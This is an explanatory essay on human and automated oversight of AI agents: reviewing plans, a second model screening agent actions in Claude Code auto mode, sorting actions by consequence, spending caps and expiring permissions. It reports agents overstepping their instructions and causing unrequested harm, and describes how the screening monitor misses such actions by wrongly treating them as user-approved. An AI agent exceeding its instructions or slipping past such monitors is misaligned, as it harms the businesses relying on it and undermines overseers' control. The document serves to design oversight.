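| A second model screens requests | Handles what the model stops or passes on | Nobody sees what the model wrongly allows |

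People seem to engage more with plans than with single requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. But it does suggest that they read the plans, whereas someone who has already approved dozens of commands may approve the next one without reading it.

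A plan has to be specific to be worth approving. The wholesaler's reviewer learns almost nothing from "Clear the March invoices". The reviewer can check "Pay the 64 matched invoices under £2,000, write to the nine suppliers whose invoices don't match, and change no supplier records", and software can enforce its limits. If the agent then finds what looks like a duplicate supplier, it has to ask before changing the records.

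Screening by a second model removes most approval requests. In the system described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read information go ahead without this screening. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect them in the version history. The second model checks everything else, including commands and anything that reaches outside the project. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans.

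In the experiment with paid testers, the screening model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring approval from both the model and a tester would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with screening. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

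The screening did worse when Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The model missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A plan with explicit limits would make that mistake less likely.

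The model blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Its fast first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. If an agent took 400 harmless actions a day, the first stage alone would block 34 of them instead of one or two. The bank faced the same trade-off when it set its alert threshold.

Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers use). A company can therefore combine the designs by having a person approve the plan and the consequential actions, and a second model screen the other actions.

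### Sorting 400 actions by consequence

Suppose the wholesaler's agent proposes 400 actions a day. Reviewing them all for 30 seconds each takes 3 hours 20 minutes. If only 20 are consequential, the reviewer could instead spend ten minutes on each of those in the same time, which is enough to open the invoice, compare the bank details with an earlier payment and phone the supplier.

Suppose an AI agent takes 8,000 actions in a month of 20 working days. Of these, 400 are consequential and include eight mistakes that would cost £5,000 each, while 7,600 are minor and include 76 mistakes that would cost £20 each. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on every action and catches 15% of the mistakes saves about £6,200. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each consequential action and catches 60% of those mistakes saves £24,000, though the minor mistakes, which go unreviewed, cost £1,520.

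The 60% catch rate is a guess, which the company should check with seeded cases. But sorting is still the better choice in this example if the longer review catches more than about 16% of the serious mistakes. At 60%, sorting would be worse only if the average minor mistake cost more than about £1,580, and then the company would have been wrong to class those actions as minor.

The company should sort actions by their effects, because an agent may use the same command to send a minor message to a colleague and a consequential one to 4,000 customers. It should mainly consider whether someone can undo the action, how much money it moves and whether anyone outside the company will see it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible. Nearly half of that sample was software work, however, and an agent that makes payments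 will have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

How many cases a person should review also depends on the agent. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems that audit patients' records, with a rule that sent some of the verdicts to a clinician. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, the more accurate one needed human review of 39.2% of cases, about a third more than the 29.6% the other needed.

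Chatrath and colleagues choose the cheapest rule that meets the target on one set of cases and then check it on another. For finished verdicts, they can do both by replaying saved results. Rules for approving a stream of actions are harder to test, because rejecting one action changes what the agent does next. The wholesaler would have to run or simulate the agent under each rule it wanted to compare.

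### When minor actions add up

The main objection to sorting is that actions classed as minor can do serious harm together. If the wholesaler lets the agent make payments under £50 without approval, 300 mistaken payments of £40 cost £12,000, and no reviewer sees any of them. The merged supplier record is worse, because one minor action causes errors in many later ones. Anthropic's 0.8% figure doesn't address this objection, because the researchers looked at each action in isolation and couldn't reconstruct the sequences. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the unread changes might each be harmless but together produce a program that none of the company's engineers understands.

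A company can limit the damage from a long run of mistakes by restricting what the agent can reach. The wholesaler could cap the agent's unapproved payments at a total of £2,000 a day, so the agent would have to ask for approval after 50 payments of £40. The wholesaler could also let the agent change only the records of suppliers in that day's batch. Amazon partly blames the lack of such a limit for the incident involving an AI tool, saying its systems let one team's error have a broader impact than they should have.

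The company can also make more actions reversible. It could hold the agent's payments until four o'clock, keep the old versions of merged records, and save emails as drafts for an hour before sending them. Some actions then become minor because the company has time to undo them.

But someone still has to notice the mistake in time. Restoring a supplier's record doesn't recover money that has already left the bank, or win back a supplier who stopped delivering after three wrong reminders. The reviewer therefore needs to check the day's actions together as well as one by one. Cutting each of the 20 reviews from ten minutes to nine frees 20 minutes for this. Shortly before four o'clock, the reviewer could compare the payments due to each supplier, and the number of merged records, with those of a normal day. This would probably reveal the bad merge, because one supplier would be due twice its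 usual amount and another nothing.

Limits also tend to loosen. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, presumably to avoid interruptions, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. The wholesaler could make such permissions expire after a month and have a manager who doesn't work with the agent every day decide whether to renew them. Renewal should count as one of the consequential actions, even though it moves no money, because it approves hundreds of later requests in advance.
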